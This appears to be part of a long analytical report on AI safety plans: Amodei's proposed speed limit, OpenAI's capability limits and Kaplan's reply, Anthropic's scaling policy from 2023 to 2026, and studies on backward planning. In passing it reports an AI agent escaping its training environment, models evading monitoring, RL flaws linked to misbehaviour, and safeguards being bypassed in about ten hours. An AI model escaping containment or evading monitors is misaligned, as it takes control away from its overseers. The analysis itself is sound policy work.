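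The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this work. Anthropic has started with 14 days, and Parekh reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

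Congress would have to supply the rest. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027. But the White House may be unreceptive, and Parekh points out that any bill needs the president's signature. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, which gives the plan a modest fallback because a state could act if Congress didn't.

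Without a law, only the voluntary part of the plan remains. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so short that he can hardly respond to it. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the abilities he fears. Waiting 14 days for each would add twelve weeks in total. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, so it is fairer to judge it as the start of an unfinished plan than as the whole plan, though Anthropic controls only that start.

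Amodei's September plan called for the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomes a hotline that the two governments have since set up for reporting incidents. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this falls well short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so if only the United States slowed down, China would catch up before the risks became that small.

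Whether Lifland is right depends on how hard it is to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a year or two of extra care is enough, the American lead may allow for it. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise is also a fallback, but when he makes it he doesn't name any evidence that would trigger it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the belief that companies can build AI safely in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

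Unusually, Lifland's own plan includes a fallback in case its main proposal fails. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. But every month of an unsuccessful pause would use up some of the lead that the fallback depends on.

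### A shared limit and how companies could get round it

On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The end condition is continued human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company must show its safeguards are good enough before passing a threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

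Setting a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. AI developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power *L*. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of about 8, so it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing code.

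Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for releasing figures that companies usually keep secret, and published Anthropic's own, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

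A company could also cheat easily by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A company that obeyed the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

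Kaplan's second and third objections are that companies would respond to the limit in ways that make it less useful or even harmful. Pachocki could have checked every past model, found that loss tracked ability fairly well in pretraining, and still missed this problem, because no company had yet had a reason to manipulate the loss. A competitor pointed it out publicly in less than two weeks. Kaplan has an interest in how any such rule turns out, and the scores are Anthropic's, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on them.

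It doesn't defeat the proposal either. Pachocki had suggested basing limits on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan offers three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one.

The larger gaps are in how the limits would be set and enforced. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do recognize that cautious companies could fall behind competitors who carry on, so they argue that the rules must be shared. But Parekh finds no government role and no enforcement in the proposal, and without those a shared rule lasts only as long as every company wants to keep it.

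### The plans and the five kinds of hidden failure

The table checks each plan against the five kinds of hidden failure. "Yes" means the planners offer a way to deal with the failure, "partly" means they raise it or deal with some of it, and "no" means none of their main steps addresses it. "AI Survival Stories" is not in the table because Cappelen and his colleagues sort possible outcomes rather than propose steps.

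| Plan | Missing condition | Shared cause | Reaction by others | Unfinished plan | Failure after the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of victory (2024) | partly | partly | partly | no | yes |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | partly | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Barnett and Scher | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Amodei | partly | partly | partly | partly | no |
| OpenAI | no | no | partly | partly | partly |

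Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Google DeepMind gets a "partly" for reactions because it expects attackers to adapt to its safeguards, though it says much less about rival developers. Amodei gets a "partly" for missing conditions because he names the institutions that would have to act, though they have not agreed to. Under unfinished plans, he and OpenAI both get some credit for their thresholds. If a company can't move to a stronger model until its safeguards are ready, a delay in the safety work also delays the dangerous step. This protection fails if the company or a competitor ignores the threshold.

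No plan fully addresses what happens if it is left unfinished. The planners describe what should happen if a safeguard fails or a scenario turns bad, but they say much less about what their early steps would leave behind if the later ones never came. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have little lasting effect, but a national project that stopped halfway could leave an arms race behind.

A "no" may only mean that a company or government has kept its contingency plan private, since a rival could learn from a published fallback what it would settle for, and an attacker could learn where to look. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its November proposal that in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Someone who had judged the company in October by its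 published plans would have missed the pause. Readers can just as easily give a company too much credit, because a promise to stop is easy to publish and they can't tell from the text whether the company would keep it.

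## One plan in use: Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders learn how firm a promise to stop is when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it in February 2026. The company has published every version of the policy and its own assessment of what worked, so readers can compare what it expected with what happened.

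### Build the safeguards in time, or pause

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. METR first described it publicly in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

Anthropic wrote its conditions as if-then rules and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon required ASL-3, which included filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft. If the company couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, it had to pause. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and hoped to define them once it knew more about models that capable.

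Anthropic set its thresholds by starting from possible failures, but it chose its safeguards by working backward from success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalls that people derived the safeguards from "abstract views" of what would make the risk low, without first asking what a company could achieve. Anthropic also worked backward when it hoped the policy would have wider influence, starting from a world in which rivals and governments had come to accept strict rules.

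### Four hoped-for effects

Anthropic (2026) listed those hopes as a theory of change when it announced version 3.0, and assessed how each had turned out. It wrote the list two and a half years after the first version, so the list may be neater than what people had in mind in 2023.

| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forcing function | Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and build them faster | worked |
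| Race to the top | Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws | largely worked |
| Consensus about risk | When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act | mostly failed |
| Coordination with governments | By the time the safeguards were too hard for one company, governments would see the danger and help | had not happened |

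The forcing function has the most detailed evidence. Karnofsky credits the policy with Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with weapons. Making them reliable took work across the company. Engineers had to run them cheaply inside the main product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some teams would have made this a priority and others wouldn't, and the classifiers would have been weak. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost.

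Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that they achieved much. In a reply to Karnofsky, he estimated that a person could get around any current model's safeguards with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

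The race to the top led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. But the laws mainly require developers to publish and follow a framework, and Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause.

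### The zone of ambiguity

To build a consensus about risk, Anthropic needed to show that a model had crossed a threshold. It expected some uncertainty, and the first version of its policy called for a safety margin so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. When early critics worried about ambiguous results, a defender of the policy pointed to this margin. But in October 2024 Anthropic reported that its methods could not support confident predictions about the margin's size, and it left the figure out of version 2.0.

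The problem was worst for biological weapons. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available.

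Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway as a precaution, but a company that is uncertain has a weak case for asking everyone else to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious risk and late enough to convince governments that the risk was real.

Ambiguity also caused problems inside the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to slow down or pause if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The pressure mattered because the calls were becoming harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating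 AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published the rewritten policy two weeks later.

### Safeguards that one company could not build

People generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND on the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and expected any developer to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

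Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the company to reach ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or make small improvements and hope the models crossed the thresholds later than expected. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is "ambitious but achievable".

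Anthropic said it needed to rewrite the policy because of a combination of unclear test results, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and next safeguards that were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy also had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.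 Anthropic would then have to admit the danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by states has moved to the second list. The company still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research:

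- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

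If the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless, neither promise applies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, the company stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it said had always been true. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the two situations, but neither addition obliges it to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

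The new policy hasn't ended the ambiguity. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold for automated research at a model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one. In version 3.1, it had to explain that this meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it also ruled out the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

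### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky gives more weight to flaws in the policy's design. He began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, and says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known when the new version appeared. He also denies that companies are stuck in a race they would all like to leave, and thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity.

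Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He reprints an exchange about the first version of the policy, in which a critic complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

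The written policy always allowed for revision, and the escape clause made the promise conditional. But Mowshowitz points out that the clause applied to another developer reaching a threshold without proper safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to do so. Karnofsky accepts that the company gave people the impression of a firm commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new policy but says he and his colleagues showed "pretty poor judgement" in making the old one sound ironclad.

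Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants it to answer for the promise. He and Mowshowitz are largely concerned that a government or rival that has watched a company withdraw a commitment when keeping it became difficult has less reason to rely on the next one. Any agreement to slow down together would depend on the parties relying on each other's commitments. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for long enough to hurt the company. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model is short compared with the years that security against state hackers might take.

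Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because it is honest. They value the new requirement to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, but warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for federal law that autumn partly met that criticism.

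### The wider plan of 2024

Many people in AI safety had built their own hopes on policies like Anthropic's. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective in three parts from April, reconstructs the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

- Buy time, mainly through company commitments to pause when tests showed danger. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead that it could afford to slow down.
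- Build AI systems strong enough to double or triple the productivity of researchers, and keep them under control with techniques that might not work on anything stronger.
- Use those systems' work to find technical and political solutions for the more powerful AI to come.

The plan's supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be political will for conditional pauses. They doubted that people could solve alignment in time without help from AI. They also assumed that fairly weak systems could do much of the alignment work, and that researchers could describe the problems precisely enough to hand them over. They put the least effort into the last step, which many hoped to improvise. A reader objected that this was the plan of one circle within AI safety, not of the whole field.

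By April 2026 the retrospective's author had concluded that companies were unlikely to keep voluntary commitments. Most companies had adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which did not mention withdrawing a model. AI was advancing faster than the plan allowed for, the more ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded, and the US administration openly opposed AI safety work. The field had also concentrated so much of its talent at Anthropic that it had little independence left, so a mistake by the company would affect most of the plan.

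The view in April was that some things had gone better than expected. Anthropic's models had become as good as OpenAI's, though many people had doubted in 2024 that it could keep up with richer rivals. Improvised methods for controlling models had kept working at higher levels of ability than some had predicted. European governments seemed more willing to defy the United States if they became convinced of the danger. The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September suggests that the good record on control may not last.

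### How much time the plans assumed

An if-then rule requires a safeguard only when the ability appears, but it still depends on forecasts because safeguards take time to build. If protection against state hackers takes four years and models reach the threshold in two, the rule requires a two-year pause that nobody had planned. Anthropic also needed time to define the later levels, finish its laboratory studies and persuade governments.

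Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd was more optimistic than most, but had predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and models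 reached 94% by September.

Forecasters did better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most tests. It was almost exact on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it was 20 percentage points short. A plan may therefore be sound if it depends on what AI can do in one year, but not if it depends on the next three. Neither source records how much time Anthropic's planners thought they had, but if they shared the usual view among experts, they probably expected more time than they got.

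### The failures by kind

Most of the RSP's problems came from missing conditions. To succeed, it needed tests that could settle whether a model was dangerous, governments willing to act on the results, and help from security agencies against state hackers. Anthropic worked on the tests and paid for studies. It could lobby governments, but no one in the plan had the power to make them act.

The unclear tests were also a shared cause of these problems. They weakened Anthropic's case to other companies and to governments, and they put pressure on its staff to find that models were safe. They would also have weakened a pause. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped without clear evidence of danger would seem to be crying wolf. Fast progress was a second shared cause, because it left less time for the tests, the safeguards and the politics.

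The reactions of others are harder to judge. Rivals copied the policy, as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also feared that they would race ahead while it paused. That prediction is plausible but untested, because Anthropic changed the rule before it required a pause. In its own text, Anthropic describes that situation as one that "has not yet arisen".

The RSP was also an unfinished plan. Anthropic implemented ASL-3 but never fully defined the levels above it. The completed part led to better filters and several laws on openness, but also to much distrust. The wider plan of 2024 could leave something worse, because developers are carrying out its second step, building AI systems that speed up research, without the extra time the first step was supposed to provide.

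Anthropic's policy is a milder case of a plan failing after it reaches its goal. Anthropic wanted other companies to adopt similar policies, and they did, but many of those policies would not stop a dangerous model. Karnofsky has concluded that companies should compete on what they do, not on the text of their policies.

### Who saw the failures coming

Many people now say they expected this, but statements from 2023 are better evidence than memories. METR wrote in its founding post that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and that such policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by a supporter of such policies, also says that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation. It lists a higher chance of a pause as a benefit of Anthropic's policy, whereas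 Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

A month after the first version appeared, simeon_c (2023) argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the framework lacked basic parts of risk management and let companies oversell their efforts. He proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that nobody would think they were firmer than they were. In a reply to Karnofsky, he also asked supporters who were assuming that advanced AI was a long way off to say so openly. Habryka recalls repeatedly telling people that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. His account is retrospective, but after Hubinger said there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, Habryka set up a prediction market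 on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate was near zero.

The political failure was harder to foresee. Karnofsky points out that these policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were close to their peak, a few months after leading AI scientists publicly warned of catastrophe and shortly before a British summit and an American executive order on AI. Someone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected governments to do far more by 2026 than they did. It is also easy to remember only the warnings that came true. simeon_c expected the framework to do more harm than good by default. The filters and laws that followed are evidence against that, but nobody has weighed them against the false reassurance he feared.

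One company's history can show how a failure came about, but not how common such failures are. Karnofsky, who was well placed to judge, believes the filters would have been weaker without the policy. Nobody knows whether a pre-mortem in 2023 would have led to a different policy.

METR asked in 2023 how the policy might fail, and its answer included the danger that Anthropic cited in 2026. Its remedy was an escape clause. A company that went ahead because others were racing would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and call for immediate limits on everyone. This remedy depended on the rest of the plan going well, because it needed clear evidence of danger and a government prepared to listen. Both turned out to be missing.

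## Experiments on planning backward from a goal

In all four of their experiments, Wiese and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to plan backward expected to finish later than the other participants. This is evidence against the idea that planning backward makes people more optimistic, at least about timing.

### Four experiments on finishing times

One group planned backward, another planned forward from the first step, and a third got no instruction about the order. Everyone then predicted when they would start, how many hours they would work and when they would finish.

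In the date-night experiment, 232 students filled in a timeline divided into half hours. It ran from 8:00 back to 2:00 for the backward planners and from 2:00 to 8:00 for the others. In the next experiment, 136 students imagined they had a 12-page paper due in two weeks, with a 2% bonus for every day they handed it in early. The last two experiments used real projects that participants chose. In one, 147 students picked a project due within a month. In the other, 187 online workers picked one due within two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reports.

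| How long before the deadline people expected to finish | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing a paper (imagined) | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Pooled over the four experiments, the effect is a modest but consistent 0.39 standard deviations. Backward planners also tended to expect to start later but not to work more hours, so they had moved the whole schedule closer to the deadline. They may have begun thinking at the deadline and not moved far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains everything, but they couldn't test it.

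A later prediction is more accurate only if people finish later. To find out, the researchers wrote to the online workers after two weeks and asked what had happened.

| | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made a plan | 61 | 62 | 64 |
| People who reported finishing | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| Finish they had predicted (days before deadline) | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Actual finish (days before deadline) | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
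| How much later than predicted (days) | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Forward planners finished almost two days later than they had predicted, and backward planners only about four hours later. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by making predictions later, without a corresponding effect on when people finished. But backward planning could also have helped people do the work as much as it helped them foresee delays, and the figures fit that explanation at least as well. Compared with the average of the other two groups, backward planners predicted a finish 0.64 days closer to the deadline but actually finished 0.76 days further ahead of it, so more than half of the reduction in bias came from finishing sooner. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

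### The people who never finished

These errors come only from the 125 people who reported finishing. Another 26 didn't answer the follow-up, and 36 answered but didn't report finishing. Every project was supposed to have a firm deadline within the two weeks, so most of those 36 had probably missed theirs, and their predictions were probably among the most optimistic. Leaving them out likely makes the average errors in all three groups too small.

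Among backward planners, 72% reported finishing, compared with 69% of forward planners and 59% of those with no set order. Some people didn't reply, and it is hard to say how this affects the comparison because nobody knows how many of them had also finished.

The experiment on students' own projects has a similar gap. The researchers dropped 17 students who, after planning by their assigned method, predicted that they would finish after their deadline. A planning method ought to help people foresee such failures. If working backward had made more students realise they would be late, dropping them would have hidden the effect.

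### Whether backward planners expect more obstacles

For AI safety planning, it matters more whether working backward reveals obstacles. Wiese and colleagues asked people to rate how hard it would be to stick to their plan, and how likely they were to need extra steps, run into problems or lose time to interruptions. Among people planning for the date, backward planners averaged 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 or 3.9 in the other groups. Backward planners also expected more difficulty with the imaginary paper, though by an oversight the researchers asked only about sticking to the plan.

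The effect did not appear among students or online workers with real projects. This is discouraging because they had actual deadlines to meet. But the researchers had also replaced the timeline with an empty text box, so they can't tell which change removed the effect.

They report a pooled effect on obstacles of 0.33 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high, because their summary of effect sizes repeats the first experiment's numbers almost exactly for the last experiment. The last experiment's averages give an effect of about 0.2, which would lower the pooled figure to about 0.27. The same correction hardly changes the result for finishing times.

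These ratings record how likely people thought obstacles were. Nobody checked whether backward planners had identified the obstacles that later delayed them. People who expected more obstacles also didn't reliably predict a later finish in any of the experiments, so expecting obstacles may not be why backward planners thought they would take longer.

### Backward planning and confidence

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found something closer to what critics of backcasting fear. Their paper, *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, reports that backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, thought success more likely, felt less short of time and performed better. The researchers ran five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*. In one, 44 students planned for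 an exam by arranging the same 15 activities, with half the students working in reverse.

*Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (Ünlü, 2024) describes several of the experiments. When students planned for a real exam, forward and backward planners hoped for similar grades, but the backward planners scored significantly higher. The benefit depended on how complicated the planning was. For a final exam, backward planners had a clearer idea of their steps and were more confident. For a simpler midterm, they were no more motivated than forward planners and felt more pressed for time.

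Park explains the results in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference*. A backward planner first imagines that she has reached her goal, which makes it feel closer, and from each step she writes down she can work out what has to come just before it. A forward planner keeps meeting alternative routes, loses sight of the essential steps and becomes less confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that people who start from the end assume their effort succeeded, while planning forward forces people to think about what might prevent success. That conflicts with the ratings from the date and the paper, where backward planners expected more trouble than forward planners did.

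A student revising for an exam loses little by ignoring alternative routes, since the exam will take place and she knows roughly how to prepare, but an AI safety planner may need those alternatives. If working backward helps the planner see one route clearly but leads her to ignore the others, she may produce the kind of depth-first plan that Google DeepMind's critic complained about.

Greater confidence may be justified, especially if the more confident students also do better. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same students' expectations with their results, but according to Ünlü, the exam grades and the ratings of likely success came from separate experiments.

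### Two attempts to extend the result

Ünlü tried to reproduce the effect in a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. She asked 104 people to imagine that they worked for a paper-clip company and had to organise a talk for its customers in either one month or six. She gave them 19 activities to put in order, working either forward or backward.

Planning direction made no difference to motivation or to how clear the plan seemed. Backward planning felt harder, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.4 for forward planning. With one month to go, backward planners thought success less likely than forward planners did. With six months, they thought it somewhat more likely, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ünlü nevertheless concludes that backward planning raises confidence in distant goals. A safer reading is that the effect of direction on confidence depended on the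 time available, and that nobody has shown an advantage at six months. Ünlü sized her groups to detect a large effect, so she could easily have missed a small one.

She supplied all 19 activities, and Park and colleagues supplied the 15 in their exam study, so these planners had no chance to notice a missing step. The results show how people feel about a complete list of steps when they read it forward or backward.

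Backcasting more closely resembles the "visioning" exercises that companies sell, in which people imagine their ideal future self and then work back to the present. Boulton (2019) tested this with undergraduates in three studies, reported in *Started from the future now we're here*, a master's thesis at Wilfrid Laurier University. Backward planning somewhat increased motivation for short-term visions but not for long-term ones, and it didn't make the imagined future feel any closer. Boulton called the findings relatively inconsistent and advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

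### Reversing the steps and assuming success

A planner who backcasts lists the steps in reverse and assumes the goal will be reached. The experiments mostly test the effect of reversing the steps. In the date-night study, everyone planned to be ready for the date, and the forward planners assumed success as much as the backward planners did.

This helps explain how both main findings can be true. A student working back from a Friday exam may see that she has to summarise her notes on Thursday, so she must read chapter 8 by Wednesday, when she has a late shift at work. She now expects to finish later than she had thought. Once she has moved the reading to Tuesday, she may also be more confident that she will pass. Planning backward has exposed an obstacle within the task and raised her confidence in the goal, but it gives her no reason to ask whether chapter 8 will be in the exam.

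Imagining success may not be enough to produce that confidence. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students listed their personal goals. Some then pictured achieving each of their nine most important goals three times, while a comparison group searched for rotated letters on a screen. Picturing success did not make students think it more likely, although earlier studies had found that it did for other kinds of future event. After ten minutes with a jigsaw puzzle, the students who had pictured success rated its likelihood 0.31 points lower on a seven-point scale than the comparison group did. This difference is less certain because the analysis adjusted for how emotional each task felt, and most of the difference would probably disappear without the adjustment.

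So the confidence that Park and colleagues found may come from having a clear route to the goal rather than from imagining success. To find out, researchers would have to vary the order in which people plan the steps independently of whether they assume success. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested part of this by comparing people who imagined success with people who imagined failure.

Informal evidence suggests that the assumption can do harm on its own. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes workshops in which people played the puzzle game Baba Is You without being allowed to experiment. They had to write out a complete solution, estimate how likely each step was to work, and try to get it right the first time. Three fairly junior alignment researchers each looked at a level and decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true.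 They gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and gave it about 70% too. All nine of these predictions were wrong.

If the predictions had been well calibrated and independent, that would happen less than once in 30,000 tries. But each person made three predictions about the same level, so they weren't independent. There was also no comparison group, and Raemon points out that puzzle designers try to mislead players. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given himself suitably low odds.

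Somebody had designed the level to be solvable, so when the three researchers could see only one way through, they had some reason to think it would work. They still underestimated how many solutions they hadn't thought of. Someone planning for AI safety who reasons that her assumption must hold because the situation is otherwise hopeless doesn't have that excuse, since nobody has guaranteed that her problem can be solved.

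Raemon doesn't blame this on working backward, which he recommends for such puzzles because players who work forward waste time on parts of the level that are easy to move but irrelevant to winning. He later added that the people in his workshops had mostly worked forward until they got stuck, and only then made the assumption they needed. A planner can therefore assume success whether working forward or backward.

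### From two-week projects to AI plans

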